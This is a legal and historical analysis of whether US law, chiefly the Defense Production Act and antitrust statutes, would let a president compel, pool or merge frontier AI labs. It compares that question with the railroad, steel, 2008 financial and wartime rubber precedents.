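Title II of the original 1950 act allowed the president to requisition equipment, supplies and materials, along with the facilities needed to make or operate them. The president had to determine that the country's defense needed the property and that the need was too urgent to wait for another source. He also had to exhaust every other means of getting it on fair terms first, and the government had to pay just compensation. Congress let the title lapse in 1953, as the Korean War was ending, and has never restored it.

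The absence of the requisition power in Title II is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the DPA to take a data centre. Congress put allocation in one title and requisition in another, and it attached conditions and a duty to pay to requisition. If allocation had already included the power to take a factory from its owner, Title II would have had little purpose. A defender of broad presidential power could reply that allocation redirects the use of property for a time, whereas requisition transfers the property itself. That argument may justify an order to reserve computing time, but anyone who makes it concedes that a president can no longer use the act to take ownership of the computers or give it to someone else.

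A president would also struggle to seize them without a statute, given the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against the seizure of the steel mills. Some narrower seizure laws remain, such as the Military Selective Service Act, which lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders. But those orders must be for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work, so the law applies much more readily to a tank factory than to a commercial data centre whose customers are mostly businesses.

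Model weights raise a different difficulty because labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell the weights of their leading models. A lab that received an order for them could answer that it does not supply them. The government could copy the weights without depriving the lab of them, and in a limited sense the military already has copies. Anthropic supplies models that run on Pentagon systems, and it cannot alter them or shut them down once they are there. But permission to run a model does not include permission to retrain it or give it to a competitor.

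Seized weights would also lose their value quickly. According to Judge Lin's order, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. If the government took the weights but not the researchers, it would have a very good model for a few months, after which the model would become increasingly outdated.

### The broad and narrow readings of allocation

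Most of the legal disagreement is about the Act's sweeping language on allocation. On the broad reading, that language applies as written, so a president who may allocate facilities on whatever conditions he deems necessary can decide whose work a data centre does and on what terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security already interpret their powers broadly, holding that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make.

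James Baker, a former chief judge of the US appeals court for the armed forces, takes a narrower view of the act, according to Rozenshtein. Baker argues that if Congress had intended to make companies supply unfamiliar products, it should have said so clearly. He also notes that presidents have made little use of the allocation power since the Korean War. The government has mostly used that power to ration metal, so there are few precedents for using it to reorganize an industry.

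The narrow reading is strengthened by the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authorization from Congress before they accept that a statute gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used the doctrine in early 2026 to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The administration had relied on a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. A court could similarly reason that "allocate" covers copper, and perhaps computing time, but that Congress would have used more explicit words to let a president close most of the country's leading AI projects.

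The analogy is limited because the DPA is openly a law for directing private industry, so compulsion under it is much less surprising than a tariff under an emergency powers statute. The doctrine would therefore do little to stop an order for more cloud capacity, but it becomes a real obstacle as a demand moves away from things companies already sell.

Administrations of both parties have also come to interpret the act loosely. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that they have turned it into a general tool of economic intervention by steadily widening the meaning of national defense. The complaint is mostly about subsidies under Title III, which companies accept willingly. A company compelled to act under Title I would have a reason to sue, so presidents' past use of Title III is a poor guide to what a court would permit under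 Title I.

### Four demands, from priority access to a merger

Priority access to a model is the easiest demand to defend, because the government would go to the front of the queue for a product that the lab already sells. The Pentagon's demand in February 2026 was harder to defend because it wanted Claude without the usual terms. Officials could argue that the model was the same and only the contract had changed, while Anthropic could argue that its usage limits were part of the product and that it sold Claude to no one without them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a slight advantage.

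An order to retrain Claude would be harder still to justify, since a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused, though under a different law that gave the government less legal support. A First Amendment objection might also apply if courts treat training decisions as expression. This matters for consolidation because a national project would need rival labs to help build the next model, not just serve the current one.

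The government could probably use the Defense Production Act to obtain reserved data-centre capacity. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already rent out computing power, so they could not refuse on the grounds that they don't supply it. The Pentagon, or a lab working for it, could place priority orders for a block of capacity, and the Commerce Department could order a set-aside to keep more in reserve. Displaced customers would suffer, but the act protects suppliers from damages for contracts they break in order to comply. The government or its contractor would still have to pay for the capacity. Meta would have a better argument for refusing because it built its data centres mainly for itself, though Commerce could override the refusal.

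The main legal problem is the size of the order. An order for a few percent of a cloud company's capacity resembles ordinary defense procurement. In *AI 2027*, the merged project gains 30% of the world's AI compute, and an order on that scale would amount to controlling the market. The government would then need to use its allocation authority, and perhaps make the scarcity findings too.

Transferring a rival's compute depends on the broad reading of the Act, and whether the rival owns its machines matters a great deal. Because Anthropic rents most of its compute, the government could direct Amazon and Google to serve the national project instead, without any computers changing hands. Even SpaceX, which owns most of xAI's machines, would have difficulty denying that it rents out compute, since Anthropic is one of its customers. The government might even bring about the outcome Hastings-Woodhouse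 describes, in which private labs survive but no longer have enough compute to train frontier models.

The sale of compute in *AI 2027* would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge if an owner objected. Title I does not mention making one company sell its used equipment to another, and the title that allowed the government to take such equipment has lapsed. A president who wanted the same result would do better to redirect compute rentals. Even then, an order that put a lab like Anthropic out of business would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine, which a modest set-aside could avoid.

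A forced merger lies outside the act on either reading. Title I covers contracts, materials, services and facilities. It does not let the president transfer shares, replace directors, dissolve a company into its competitor or make researchers work for a new employer. The most he could do is make independence unattractive, by taking away the compute a lab needs and then offering the lab a place in the project. Baker observes that simply having a power can give the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation. This works only if the company believes the threat. Something close to it happens in *AI 2027*, and Hegseth attempted it in February.

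### The act's expiry and H.R. 7688

The power to compel is also temporary. Most of the act, including Title I, was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap funding law extended it to December 11 (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, reported that by December 7 negotiators had still not agreed how to fund the government beyond that deadline. The president will lose the power to issue priority orders and allocations unless Congress extends the DPA in a funding deal or another bill. The act's section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date.

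A longer renewal is pending in the House, where the Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), by 41 votes to 0 on April 15. The bill would extend the act to September 30, 2031, but it would limit compulsion to national emergencies and natural disasters that the president has declared and to official public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service reads this limit as applying to all of Title I. But the bill places the limit beside the scarcity findings, so a court might decide that it restricts only control of the general market, not ordinary priority orders. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

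The emergency condition is less strict than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself, and a president ready to close rival AI labs would surely be ready to declare one first. The bill would also let officials waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies, which could weaken a company's grounds for refusing an order.

Two less prominent provisions might do more to prevent consolidation. The bill would let the government control the general distribution of a material for only one year, which could be extended by up to 180 days. A compute pool that relied on such an order would have to return the chips to the market after about 18 months, when the project in *AI 2027* would still need them. The bill would also bar the government from using the act's purchasing authority to acquire 15% or more of a company's shares. The government could buy a smaller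 stake only if the company could not raise money privately on reasonable terms, which would rule out a lab that has just sold more than $90 billion of stock to the public.

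## How fast past takeovers went in 1917, 1952 and 2008

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the DPA against Anthropic, so evidence on how fast a takeover can go has to come from other industries. The US government took control of the railroads in December 1917, most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 and three very large financial companies in September 2008. Each time it had legal control within days of deciding to act, much faster than the month that *AI 2027* allows for its merger. But the government left the companies separate in 1952 and 2008. It tried to run rivals as a single system only with the railroads, and that took much longer than the takeover itself.

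### The railroads, 1916 to 1920

President Woodrow Wilson already had the legal power he needed. An army funding law of August 29, 1916 let the president take possession of any transportation system in time of war and keep other traffic off it as far as necessary. Congress passed the law while the United States was still neutral, 16 months before Wilson used it.

The railroads first tried to coordinate on their own. On April 11, 1917, five days after Congress declared war on Germany, their executives agreed to run their lines as a "continental railway system" under a five-person board, according to *Railroad War Board*, an encyclopedia entry. The companies loaded cars more heavily and organized some pools. But federal law prohibited fuller pooling, and Attorney General Thomas Gregory refused to promise not to prosecute, according to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, a review of a history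 by Rudolph Daniels. Cunningham (1921), in *The Railroads under Government Operation*, judged the results unsatisfactory.

By late 1917 as much as 85% of the freight in some regions carried a priority tag, so the tags were useless for deciding what to move first. Priority orders for compute could have the same problem if the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and a national AI project all held them for the same chips.

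Early in December 1917, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, told Congress that either the companies should be legally allowed to combine their operations or the president should take them over. By the end of the year the railroads were asking for federal control. In a proclamation of December 26, Wilson (1917) took possession of them from noon on December 28 and put them under William McAdoo, his Treasury secretary. Directors, officers and staff were to carry on as before, in their companies' names, until McAdoo ordered otherwise. Formally, the takeover of nearly 400,000 miles of track and 1.7 million workers took two days from proclamation to possession.

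The takeover made little visible difference in the first month. McAdoo estimated that 180,000 more loaded cars than normal were clogging the eastern lines when he took charge (*Report to the President*, 1918, an account of his first seven months). In January, during severe weather, the railroads loaded 79,131 fewer cars of coal than a year earlier. On January 17 the government announced that factories in the eastern states would close for four days so that ships waiting to sail could get coal, according to Roads to the Great War (2024), a history blog. Coal traffic passed the previous year's level in February and kept growing, and by September the excess loaded cars in the East were gone.

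#### What the government agreed to pay

President Wilson took over the railroads before anyone had settled how much compensation they would receive. On January 4, 1918, he asked Congress for a compensation law and $500 million, according to the newspaper article *President Outlines Views in Address*. Congress passed the Federal Control Act on March 21, twelve weeks after the takeover (Congress, 1918).

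The act let the president guarantee each railroad an annual payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 30, 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years could receive up to $10 million a year. The government would keep any income above the guaranteed payment and cover any shortfall. The president could agree to a different sum if exceptional conditions made the average plainly unfair, for example if recent investment had not yet produced much income. A railroad that had not signed an agreement could accept up to 90% of its estimated payment. It could also put its case to three referees and then go to the Court of Claims, which heard claims against the government.

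In September 1918, more than eight months after the takeover, McAdoo and the companies were still negotiating the standard contract. By the end of July he had advanced them $204 million to cover dividends, debts and wages. The slow negotiation did not delay the trains, because the government already had possession and the companies knew they would be paid.

This formula would work poorly for AI labs because an average of past income undervalues a company whose revenue multiplies every year. OpenAI or Anthropic would surely ask for the exception, and each payment would then need its own negotiation, which the formula was meant to avoid.

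#### What pooling achieved

McAdoo divided the network into seven regions and gave each a director with authority over lines owned by many companies. Freight could then take the shortest route instead of staying on the tracks of whichever railroad had won the business. The new route from Los Angeles to Dallas and Fort Worth was more than 500 miles shorter than one shippers had often used. In one western territory, managers rerouted 8,999 cars in about 60 days and saved 195 miles on each. Baltimore & Ohio trains from Washington began to use the Pennsylvania Railroad's station in New York, so passengers no longer had to finish the trip by ferry. Across the East and West, managers cut passenger trains that had run about 47 million miles a year, many of which duplicated a competitor's service.

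Equipment was harder to unify. American railroads reportedly had 2,023 styles of freight car with parts that didn't fit one another, so a car that broke down far from home might have to wait for a part. McAdoo's staff agreed on about 12 standard types and ordered 100,000 new cars, but the order was only about 4% of the existing fleet, and they didn't expect the first deliveries until September 1918. McAdoo admitted that complete standardization would have to wait until the railroads had replaced all their equipment. A government that pooled chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia would start with a similar mixture, although chips go out of date much sooner than freight cars.

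The express companies, which carried parcels and valuables by rail, came closest to a forced merger. By July 1918 the four largest (Adams, American, Wells Fargo and Southern) had combined their business in a new company, American Railway Express. It paid the Railroad Administration just over half of its gross revenue for carrying the goods, and could pay its shareholders a 5% dividend if it earned enough. The four companies depended on McAdoo's trains, so they could not easily refuse.

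The express companies merged about six months after the government took over the railroads, and the combined company continued after federal control ended. A frontier lab that rents its computers would be in much the same position as the express companies if the government controlled the cloud companies.

Early gains on the railroads were modest. In April 1918 the larger companies moved 8.9% more freight, measured in ton-miles, than in April 1917. They also had 5.1% more cars in service, so the freight moved per car rose only about 3.6%. Some of that improvement came from heavier loading, which the railroads' own board had already encouraged. The July figures look better, with nearly 10% more freight reaching Philadelphia and Pittsburgh than a year earlier, in 6.5% fewer cars. McAdoo was reporting on his own performance, but he conceded that many of the changes were only about two months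 old and that he could not yet measure their effect.

The railroads' record in the Second World War weakens the case that the government had to take them over in 1917. A review in Railway Age points out that, under private operation, they carried more people and supplies than in the First World War, with less congestion and fewer cars and locomotives. The reviewer, Tom White, spent most of his career in public relations for the railroads' trade association, and better equipment probably explains part of the difference. Congress had also changed the law in 1920, giving the Interstate Commerce Commission more authority over how railroads used and moved their freight cars. The commission could now order some of the pooling that had been illegal in 1917, so the government no longer had to take over the railroads to get it.

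#### The bill and the return

Federal control of the railroads lost $1,123.5 million over 26 months, according to the official estimate that Time reported. The government spent another $536 million guaranteeing the railroads' earnings for six months after it returned them. The total was more than three times the $500 million that Congress had first provided. The companies also claimed $768 million for poor maintenance. Wages account for part of the loss. McAdoo raised the lowest wages by 43% and backdated the increases to January 1918, but his 25% rise in freight rates took effect only in June.

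The Supreme Court upheld federal control in June 1919, after North Dakota challenged the higher rates. By then the fighting had been over for seven months and the railroads were waiting for Congress to decide their future. The 1918 act allowed federal control to continue for up to 21 months after the peace treaty took effect, but McAdoo wanted five years. According to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, he argued that 21 months was too short to plan and carry out improvements to the whole system, even if the companies agreed to the plan.

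Congress refused, and the railroads went back to their owners on March 1, 1920. The Railroad Administration was still settling accounts in the 1930s and closed in 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. In *Railroads and Government*, Dixon (1922) judged the first year of federal operation necessary and on the whole successful, but found the second unsatisfactory because the government spent it waiting.

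### The steel mills, 1952

President Harry Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union had first threatened to walk out in December 1951, then postponed the strike while a federal board considered the dispute. In March 1952 the board proposed terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. On April 4 the union called a strike for just after midnight on April 9.

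A few hours before the steel strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them as managers for the United States, and they obeyed under protest, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

The companies went straight to court. On April 30 a district judge ordered Sawyer to stop holding the mills, but the appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and 13, and ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2. He gave the mills back, and the workers began a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

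Truman held the steel mills for 55 days without legal authority, but he could return them to their owners more or less as he had found them. In 55 days at an AI lab, officials could copy the model weights and learn the research methods, and no court could undo what they had learned. The merger in *AI 2027* takes about a month, so a president whose order was later ruled illegal might still get much of what he wanted, provided an appeals court let him keep control during the case.

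That danger would also give a judge a strong reason to block the order at the start. In 1952 the government argued that the companies could wait and claim compensation afterwards. The Supreme Court replied that owners might be unable to recover money for an unlawful seizure, and that the damage to a working business would be very hard to measure. Both points would apply to a lab whose lead over competitors lasts only a few months.

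#### Jackson's three levels of presidential power

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it to him. Two statutes allowed the government to take property, but Truman had not met their conditions. One was the DPA's requisition title, still in force in 1952, whose procedure the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in emergency labor disputes. Black did not accept that Truman's position as commander in chief gave him that power, even with American troops fighting in Korea.

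Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson judged the president's action by how it related to the will of Congress. A president's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized his action. He then has his own powers and all those Congress can delegate, so his order fails only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power to take that action.

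If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". He has to rely on his own constitutional authority, and the result will probably depend more on events than on legal theory. A president is weakest when he acts against what Congress wants, and he can then win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

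Jackson placed the steel seizure at the weakest level of presidential power. The government admitted that no statute authorized it, and Congress had provided other options that Truman had not used. The government could take over a plant that disobeyed a compulsory order, buy property by eminent domain, or use the procedures for emergency strikes in labor law.

An order to an AI lab could fall at any of the three levels, depending on what it demanded. Congress has authorized allocation, so a president who used the DPA to reserve some data-centre capacity would probably be at the strongest level. An order to transfer one lab's computers to another is harder to place. If allocation does not cover it, the lab would argue that Congress refused the power when it let the requisition title lapse. The government could reply that letting a statute expire does not prohibit what it allowed, so the president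 is at least in the zone of twilight. A president who ordered two labs to merge without citing a statute would be making the same mistake Truman made in 1952.

The emergency in 1952 was real. Chief Justice Fred Vinson pointed out in dissent that a strike would have shut down all basic steel production in the country. The defense secretary had sworn that 84% of the output of certain alloy steels went into military goods. Truman had also told Congress twice that it could overrule him, and Congress had done nothing. Three justices thought this was enough to justify the seizure. A president who closed rival labs because China might soon overtake them would be acting on a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a strike notice, although he might well believe the danger was greater.

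### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG, 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies, chartered by Congress, that buy home loans from lenders. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages, and falling house prices threatened to ruin them. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers on July 13. Congress added the powers to a housing bill already well advanced, and President George W. Bush signed it into law as the Housing and Economic Recovery Act on July 30.

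The act let the Treasury invest in the two companies. It also created a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which could put them into conservatorship. A conservator takes over the powers of a company's directors, officers and shareholders while the company stays in business. On September 5 Paulson and the regulators told the chief executives their plan. Both boards consented the next day, and the government announced the takeover on Sunday, September 7. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. In return it received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. The government also replaced both chief executives.

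AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had even less time. It had sold protection against losses on mortgage investments. When rating agencies downgraded it on September 15, its trading partners could demand cash it did not have. The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it up to $85 billion in exchange for a 79.9% stake. The Federal Reserve used an emergency lending power dating from 1932. AIG's board accepted that evening, and a new chief executive took over within days.

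#### Why the boards agreed

All three boards were choosing between a very bad deal and something worse. AIG could not find a private lender and was about to go bankrupt. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed investors to keep buying their debt, and by September only the Treasury could reassure those investors. Their regulator could also have tried to take them over without their consent. The July law also protected the two companies' directors from shareholder lawsuits if they agreed to a conservatorship in good faith. No such law protects the executives in *AI 2027*, who accept token payments on behalf of shareholders whose companies are still valuable.

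The frontier labs are much stronger financially than AIG was. Anthropic's stock market listing brought in more than $90 billion, and OpenAI can still raise money from private investors. But a lab that had committed to years of compute payments could quickly become desperate if investors stopped funding it. The government could probably take control of that lab in a weekend, as it did with AIG, but would have to take on its bills. This is a problem for forecasts like *AI 2027*, because a failing lab is unlikely to have the best models, and its healthy rivals would still have no reason to sell.

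#### The shareholder lawsuits

Shareholders sued over all three takeovers, but no court reversed any of them. Starr International, which had been AIG's largest shareholder, claimed at least $25 billion. In 2015 a judge on the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the shares. He awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and left its shareholders with nothing. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017, holding that any claim belonged to AIG, which had decided not to sue.

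The main dispute over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac concerned an August 2012 change that gave the Treasury nearly all of their profits. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the regulator had acted within its powers as conservator, and that the 2008 law therefore barred courts from interfering. Shareholders did better with a contract claim, for which a jury awarded them $612 million in 2023, 15 years after the takeover. By then the Treasury had collected roughly $300 billion.

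A healthy lab's shareholders would have a much stronger claim to damages than AIG's did, because they could show that their shares were valuable before the takeover. They might still wait years for the money. Lawsuits over the 2008 takeovers did little to slow the government. But in 1952 the steel companies got their mills back in eight weeks, because they sought an injunction immediately and no statute authorized Truman's seizure.

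### Taking control and making rivals work as one

The four takeovers took very different lengths of time at each stage.

| Takeover | Law the government used | Time to legal control | Work to combine rivals | Main court ruling | Return to private control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Army funding law of 1916 | About three weeks from the regulator's recommendation | Began in early 1918 and was unfinished at the armistice | Upheld in June 1919 | March 1920, after 26 months |
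| Steel mills | None | Four days from the strike notice | None | Struck down in June 1952 | June 1952, after 55 days |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Housing law of July 2008 | 55 days from Paulson's request to Congress | Common bond in June 2019 | Main challenge failed in June 2021 | None by the end of 2025, after 17 years |
| AIG | Emergency lending power of 1932 | One day from the downgrade | None | Ruled unlawful in 2015, overturned in 2017 | December 2012, after four years |

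The government gained legal control quickly when Congress had already passed the necessary law. Wilson used a 16-month-old statute, and the Federal Reserve used a 76-year-old one. Paulson needed a new law and got it in 17 days, which is the best evidence that Congress could authorize an AI takeover quickly if it were frightened enough. But he was able to attach his request to a bill that was ready, and the companies needed the money, whereas a bill to close profitable labs would have rich and determined opponents.

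Combining companies takes longer than taking them over, even when one authority controls them all. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do nearly the same work, and since September 2008 a single agency has held the powers of both boards. The agency did not merge them, but in 2012 it proposed a shared system for issuing their mortgage bonds, and they began issuing a common bond in June 2019. The agency was in no hurry, so those seven years don't show how fast a government could act in an arms race. But the case does suggest that common control alone doesn't make two organizations work together.

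The railroads moved much faster, partly because the country was at war and partly because they had less to change. Their tracks already connected, nearly all had the same gauge, and cars regularly travelled over other companies' lines. But McAdoo still needed about two months to get traffic moving properly and six to eight to bring in many of his reforms. The world's AI compute has recently been doubling about every seven months. If a compute pool took as long to organize as the railroads did, it would have to be weighed against the compute the leading lab could have bought or rented in the meantime.

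### Physical assets and unchanged managers

One objection to all these comparisons is that the government took over physical assets and left the existing managers in charge. The people who operated a railroad's track and locomotives for its shareholders could do the same for the government, but most of an AI lab's value lies in its researchers and what they know.

The objection is right about steel but fits the other cases less well. Wilson's proclamation at first left railroad managers in place. Arguing that "no man can serve two masters", McAdoo soon took responsibility for operations away from the companies' presidents and required the managers who ran the lines for the government to give up their company posts. Many former company officers took federal jobs, while others stayed with the companies to look after shareholders' interests. The number of officers earning $5,000 a year or more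 fell from 2,325 to 1,925, and the highest salary fell from $100,000 to $50,000.

In 2008 the government replaced the chief executives of all three financial companies, whose assets were mostly loans, securities and contracts. A takeover can therefore be quick even when a company has little physical property and loses its chief executive. In each case, though, the government kept most of the people who knew how to do the work. McAdoo filled the senior federal posts with experienced railroad managers, according to Financial History (2024), and railroad workers got higher pay and an eight-hour day. AIG's new chief executive still had staff who knew what was in the company's contracts.

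AI researchers would be harder to keep. McAdoo never had to worry that his best engineers would leave to found a rival railroad, but AI researchers could move to a startup, a university or a foreign lab, and many own shares that would lose value in a takeover. If a national project halved the top salaries, as McAdoo did, it might lose the people it most needed. Researchers would have fewer places to go if the government had closed the other leading labs, and in a crisis some would stay out of patriotism or to work on the most capable model. But in *AI 2027* the government drops its plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive when employees protest.

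The objection is much weaker for data centres. They have land, power supplies, machines and technicians, and their operators already run them for outside customers. Those operators could serve a national project much as the railroads' staff served McAdoo, although engineers would still have to make the project's software run on different kinds of chip. None of the takeovers is a close precedent for joining the research staffs of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The express companies combined their workers within months, but those workers were mostly clerks and drivers who already did the same job, and their work did not involve inventing anything.

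## The wartime rubber agreement and today's antitrust exemptions

In December 1941 the rubber industry received a promise that rivals would not be prosecuted for working together. The Justice Department had refused the railroads the same promise in 1917. Rival oil and tyre companies shared patents and technical information and ran government-owned plants, but were still separate when the war ended. Their agreement is a natural model for a government that wants rival AI labs to work together but doesn't want to seize or merge them.

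### How rivals shared synthetic rubber

According to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026), Japan cut off 97% of the American supply of natural rubber in early 1942. The best substitute for natural rubber in tyres was Buna S, a German synthetic made from butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American patents through a long partnership with the German chemical company IG Farben. Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and U.S. Rubber dominated the American rubber business. Two of them had developed their own synthetics, and Standard claimed that its patents covered at least one of these.

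On December 19, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Attorney General Francis Biddle cleared the companies to pool their patents, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*. Time credited the pool mostly to nudges from the Justice Department, which was also investigating Standard's ties to IG Farben. The companies pooled the patents at the Rubber Reserve Company, a federal corporation set up to stockpile rubber. In February 1942 the four tyre companies agreed with the Rubber Reserve Company to make Buna S to Standard's recipe and to standardize their factory plans.

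Much remained to be negotiated after Biddle's clearance. Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, describes separate agreements on styrene in March 1942, on turning the raw rubber into usable compounds in July, and on butadiene in September. The general butadiene agreement came eight and a half months after the clearance.

Solo explains that the government chose to negotiate fixed terms over two other options. It could have seized the patents and left the owners to sue for payment, but they would have resisted strongly. Or it could have made everyone contribute their patents at once and let arbitrators set royalties later, but then nobody would have known what a patent was worth or how much the government would owe. Under the negotiated terms, the licences for making and compounding Buna S were free and reciprocal. For butadiene, the government paid an eighth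 of a cent per pound, which the companies divided among themselves. Even if it had paid that rate on all the butadiene made up to June 1944, the bill would have been only about $1.2 million.

The patents were cheap partly because the government paid for almost everything else. It financed nearly all of the 51 plants, which cost about $700 million to build. It also covered their operating expenses, leased them to the companies for a dollar a year and contracted to buy the rubber. The table shows output of Buna S, using Polymer Science Learning Center figures from 1942 onward.

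| Year | Output (long tons) | State of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | About 230 | Patent pool cleared in December |
| 1942 | 3,721 | Main sharing agreements signed |
| 1943 | 182,259 | First butadiene plant finished in April |
| 1944 | 670,268 | Largest petroleum-based plants start up |
| 1945 | 756,042 | War ends |

### How much the sharing helped

The industrial problem took more than two years to solve, although the legal one had taken only days. Butadiene was the scarcest material, and the petroleum process that Standard favored for making it was untested. In 1943, plants that made butadiene from alcohol supplied 83% of it with a third of the planned capacity. Russia, Poland and Germany had already used the alcohol process commercially for years. The pooled patents therefore did little to relieve the worst shortage. They probably helped more at the next stage, combining butadiene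 with styrene, which Field says caused no serious trouble.

Solo thinks the exchange of information worked well enough among a few large companies with their own technical committee, but badly once outsiders joined. For butadiene and styrene, requests had to go through a single technical adviser, who had two other part-time jobs. A company could request data only if it already knew that a rival had it, and it had to justify the request.

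The royalty made matters worse by giving butadiene producers a reason to avoid competitors' better processes. A producer that used only its own methods kept the full royalty of an eighth of a cent. If it switched to a competitor's better process, it had to hand over part of it, while the savings went to the government, which was covering its costs.

Other verdicts on the collaboration differ. In ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008), an industry historian says nobody now alive will see such a collaboration again. *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (Morris, 2017) concludes that the cooperative research effort, which lasted until 1956, ultimately failed and that competition produces more innovation. The two judgments are compatible because the first is mostly about getting plants running in wartime and the second is about inventing better rubber afterwards.

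A pool of AI labs would depend more on the kind of sharing that worked badly under the rubber agreement, because much of what a lab knows is unpatented. A rival's engineers would not know what to ask for. The tyre companies also had less to lose, because they were sharing how to make a substitute for a raw material they could no longer buy, and they could go on competing to sell tyres. OpenAI and Anthropic would be sharing the knowledge behind their main products.

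### What the law says about a merger of labs

The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits a merger or purchase of assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Companies planning a large deal must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and then usually wait 30 days before closing it. If either agency asks for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after both companies supply it, and a full investigation commonly takes about a year. The agencies can end the waiting period early.

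To judge how concentrated a market is, US antitrust agencies square each company's percentage share and add the results to get an index. Under guidelines issued in 2023, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this index by more than 100 points to a total above 1,800. If the five leading labs were the whole market and their shares matched the compute they were using at the end of 2025, the index would already be about 2,200. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would add about 1,100 points and give the new company 48% of the market. A court would look at sales rather than chips, but these figures are so far above the thresholds that using sales would be unlikely to change the result.

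National security would not be a defense in court, because judges consider only a merger's effect on competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court similarly rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

A president who wanted the merger could tell the agencies not to sue, but state attorneys general and injured private parties could still bring their own cases. Since 1990, the Supreme Court has allowed them to seek the breakup of a completed merger. The government could more easily buy the labs itself, because transfers to a federal agency are exempt from the notification rules and the United States is not a "person" subject to the antitrust laws. A private company buying its rivals' compute, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, would have neither protection.

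### Sharing research or computers without a merger

The Sherman Act of 1890 governs agreements between companies that stay separate. Courts condemn some of these, such as deals to fix prices or divide up customers, without considering their benefits. They judge most joint research by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. A 1984 law, extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to judge genuine joint ventures the same way. Partners who notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages.

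Much compute pooling would therefore already be legal. Anthropic needed no exemption to rent Colossus 1 from a competitor. Two labs could probably also defend a shared training run that neither could afford alone. The legal difficulty starts when labs agree that one will stop training models or that all will slow down, because antitrust law is strictest about agreements to produce less.

There is little official guidance on this. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include explicit safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity in the new guidelines. Issuing guidance would be quicker than passing an act of Congress, but it would not stop a state or a private company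 from suing.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The DPA has a formal version of the clearance that Biddle gave in 1941. Only the government can start the process. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. An official must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to go ahead.

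The companies then draft the agreement at meetings that an official chairs and antitrust officials attend. The government must announce each meeting at least a week ahead in the Federal Register, its daily record of notices, and keep a full transcript. Meetings are open to interested people unless the subject is secret or commercially sensitive.

Before the agreement can take effect, the official in charge must certify that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The attorney general must also publish a written finding that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved with a less anticompetitive arrangement or without an agreement. The Justice Department and the FTC then monitor the companies and can inspect their records. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew the certification and the finding.

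In return, the companies get a defense against federal and state antitrust suits. A company using this defense must prove that it followed the rules and acted within the agreement. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

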